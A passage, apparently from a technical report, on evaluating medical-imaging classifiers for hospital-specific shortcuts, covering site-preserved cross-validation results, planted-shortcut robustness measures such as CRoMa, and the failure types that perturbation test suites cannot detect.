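Even a difference in staining can remain detectable after slides are converted to grayscale. Howard and colleagues artificially changed the staining of 23 of 69 slides from a single hospital and trained networks to find the altered ones. The AUC was 1.00 in colour and 0.934 in grayscale. This fits the earlier point that a grey image keeps the darkness of the stain.

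These networks were trained on colour-corrected images, so the results show that those images still contained information about the hospital, but not that a classifier trained on colour images would still recognize the hospital once the colour was removed. If the classifier's shortcut depended on hue alone, a grayscale test could expose it. But a hospital's signature can include staining, tissue fixation, scanner settings and file compression, and a test suite that changes one of these at a time leaves the others intact.

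To test whether the signature affected other predictions, Howard and colleagues trained networks to predict 58 features of the tumours and patients, and compared two ways of dividing the data. The standard division allowed slides from the same hospital to appear in both the training and the test data. Preserved-site cross-validation keeps all of a hospital's slides in one or the other, and an optimization program assigns hospitals to groups so that each group has a similar share of patients with the feature. The table shows some of the results.

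| Feature | Cancer | AUC, hospitals mixed | AUC, hospitals separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry | Colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| RHOA mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| ALK gene fusion | Lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| Three years without progression | Lung squamous | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mucinous tumour type | Colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

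The AUC fell by 0.069 on average. Of the 56 features that networks could predict with the standard division, 20 were no longer detectable when the hospitals were separate. Predictions clearly grounded in how the tissue looks, such as tumour grade, mostly held up. So did predictions of microsatellite instability, the target of Schoenpflug and colleagues' stain test. Some of the largest falls involve rare mutations, and Howard and colleagues warn that chance may play a part in those.

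A fall in this test doesn't prove that a network used a shortcut, because slides from an unfamiliar hospital may be harder. Slides from the University of Chicago gave more direct evidence. Most of its patients in the breast-cancer set had African ancestry, unlike those of the other hospitals. Networks trained on Chicago slides wrongly assigned African ancestry to Chicago patients of European ancestry significantly more often than networks trained without them. They appear to have learned to associate the hospital's slides with African ancestry, although the comparison included only three patients of European ancestry.

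Hospital information in an encoder's features is weaker evidence still because, as with the PathoROB encoders, a classifier need not use it. *Biased data, biased AI* reports that a program could identify which of more than 140 institutions had supplied a TCGA slide. Its accuracy was 70% using features from a network trained on everyday objects, and more than 86% using those from a network trained to classify cancers. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment with the encoder UNI in which the disease classifier had little need of the hospital information. Removing most of that information reduced the AUC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961.

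Researchers can measure susceptibility to a shortcut by planting one. In one PathoROB test, they build training sets in which hospital and diagnosis coincide more and more often, train a simple classifier on each, and measure how much performance falls on a controlled test set. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) applies this test to 20 encoders and divides the drop in performance by the classifier's above-chance performance without the shortcut. If accuracy on a two-class task falls from 90% to 70%, for example, the classifier has lost half of its 40-point advantage over guessing.

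The study also introduces CRoMa, a measure calculated from an encoder's frozen features before any classifier is trained. Encoders with a higher CRoMa lost less to the planted shortcut, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on the three PathoROB datasets. The relationship was weaker on images from hospitals outside the training data, where unfamiliar slides also contribute to the loss.

Testers can also add signs of a disease to an X-ray, rather than the look of a particular hospital's images. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a generative program that inserts a chosen finding into a normal chest X-ray. Adding one finding also changed every tested model's scores for the other findings. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the predicted probability of a hernia. This suggests that the models use shortcuts, but the scores may also have changed because some diseases occur together or because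 the program altered more of the image than intended.

### Changes outside the suite

A perturbation suite keeps the patients, diagnoses and labels of the original test set, so it can't measure how a classifier performs when these change. The table lists the main gaps and the tests that can fill them.

| Possible fault | Test |
|---|---|
| One answer for every case of some kind | Sensitivity and specificity on clean images, for each diagnosis |
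| Worse results for some patients | Separate scores for each patient group, on clean and altered images |
| Reliance on the hospital's signature | Whole hospitals held out; scores within each hospital; a planted shortcut |
| Inflated clean score from overlapping data | Data split by patient and by clusters of similar images |
| Diagnosis absent from training | Images of that diagnosis, with a check of the model's confidence |
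| Different disease mix | A consecutive series of cases from the laboratory itself |
| Different tissue preparation | Pieces of one specimen that staff process in different ways |
| Wrong or inconsistent labels | Independent rereading, or a molecular test |

Testing by patient group needs more images than measuring an overall score. D'Amour and colleagues compared ten copies of a skin-disease classifier that differed only in their random starting weights, and found that accuracy varied more between copies within some skin types than overall. This extra variation was unlikely to be due to chance for one skin type, with 798 images, but could have been for another, with 437. A third type had only 109 images, too few to judge. They describe these results as exploratory.

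Diagnoses that were absent from training can be dangerous because the classifier has no correct answer to give. Young and colleagues took a network trained only on melanomas and moles and tested it on 132 actinic keratoses (rough, scaly patches caused by sun damage) and 1,518 seborrhoeic keratoses (harmless, wart-like growths). When it called them melanoma, it was about as confident as it was on real melanomas. They also trained networks to decline difficult cases, but these networks rejected the keratoses no more often than melanomas. Adding noise or rotation to a test set that contained only melanomas and moles would not have revealed this problem.

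A change in the disease mix can make a classifier's positive results less reliable, even if the classifier performs as well as before on each type of case. Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. In a test set where half the cases are cancer, 90% of the positive results are correct. In a screening clinic where 50 of 1,000 patients have cancer, the classifier finds 45 cancers and raises 95 false alarms, so only 32% of its positive results are correct. The mix of benign cases matters too, as the false alarms beside prostate tumours showed.

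Simulation can reproduce only some of the effects of tissue preparation. Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues stretched and compressed patches to imitate mechanical damage, but left out tissue folds because they were too difficult to generate. Howard and colleagues note that freezing and formalin fixation each produce their own artefacts. To test for these, a laboratory needs real slides prepared in both ways.

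Errors in the labels affect the clean and perturbed scores alike, so these tests don't expose them. If the pathologists who labelled the training and test images called a certain type of borderline lesion cancer, a classifier that copies their habit counts as correct at every severity of perturbation. A laboratory with a stricter definition of cancer would count the same predictions as false alarms. Pathologists from elsewhere could relabel a sample of the test images, without seeing the original labels, to show how much of the score depends on one group's habits.
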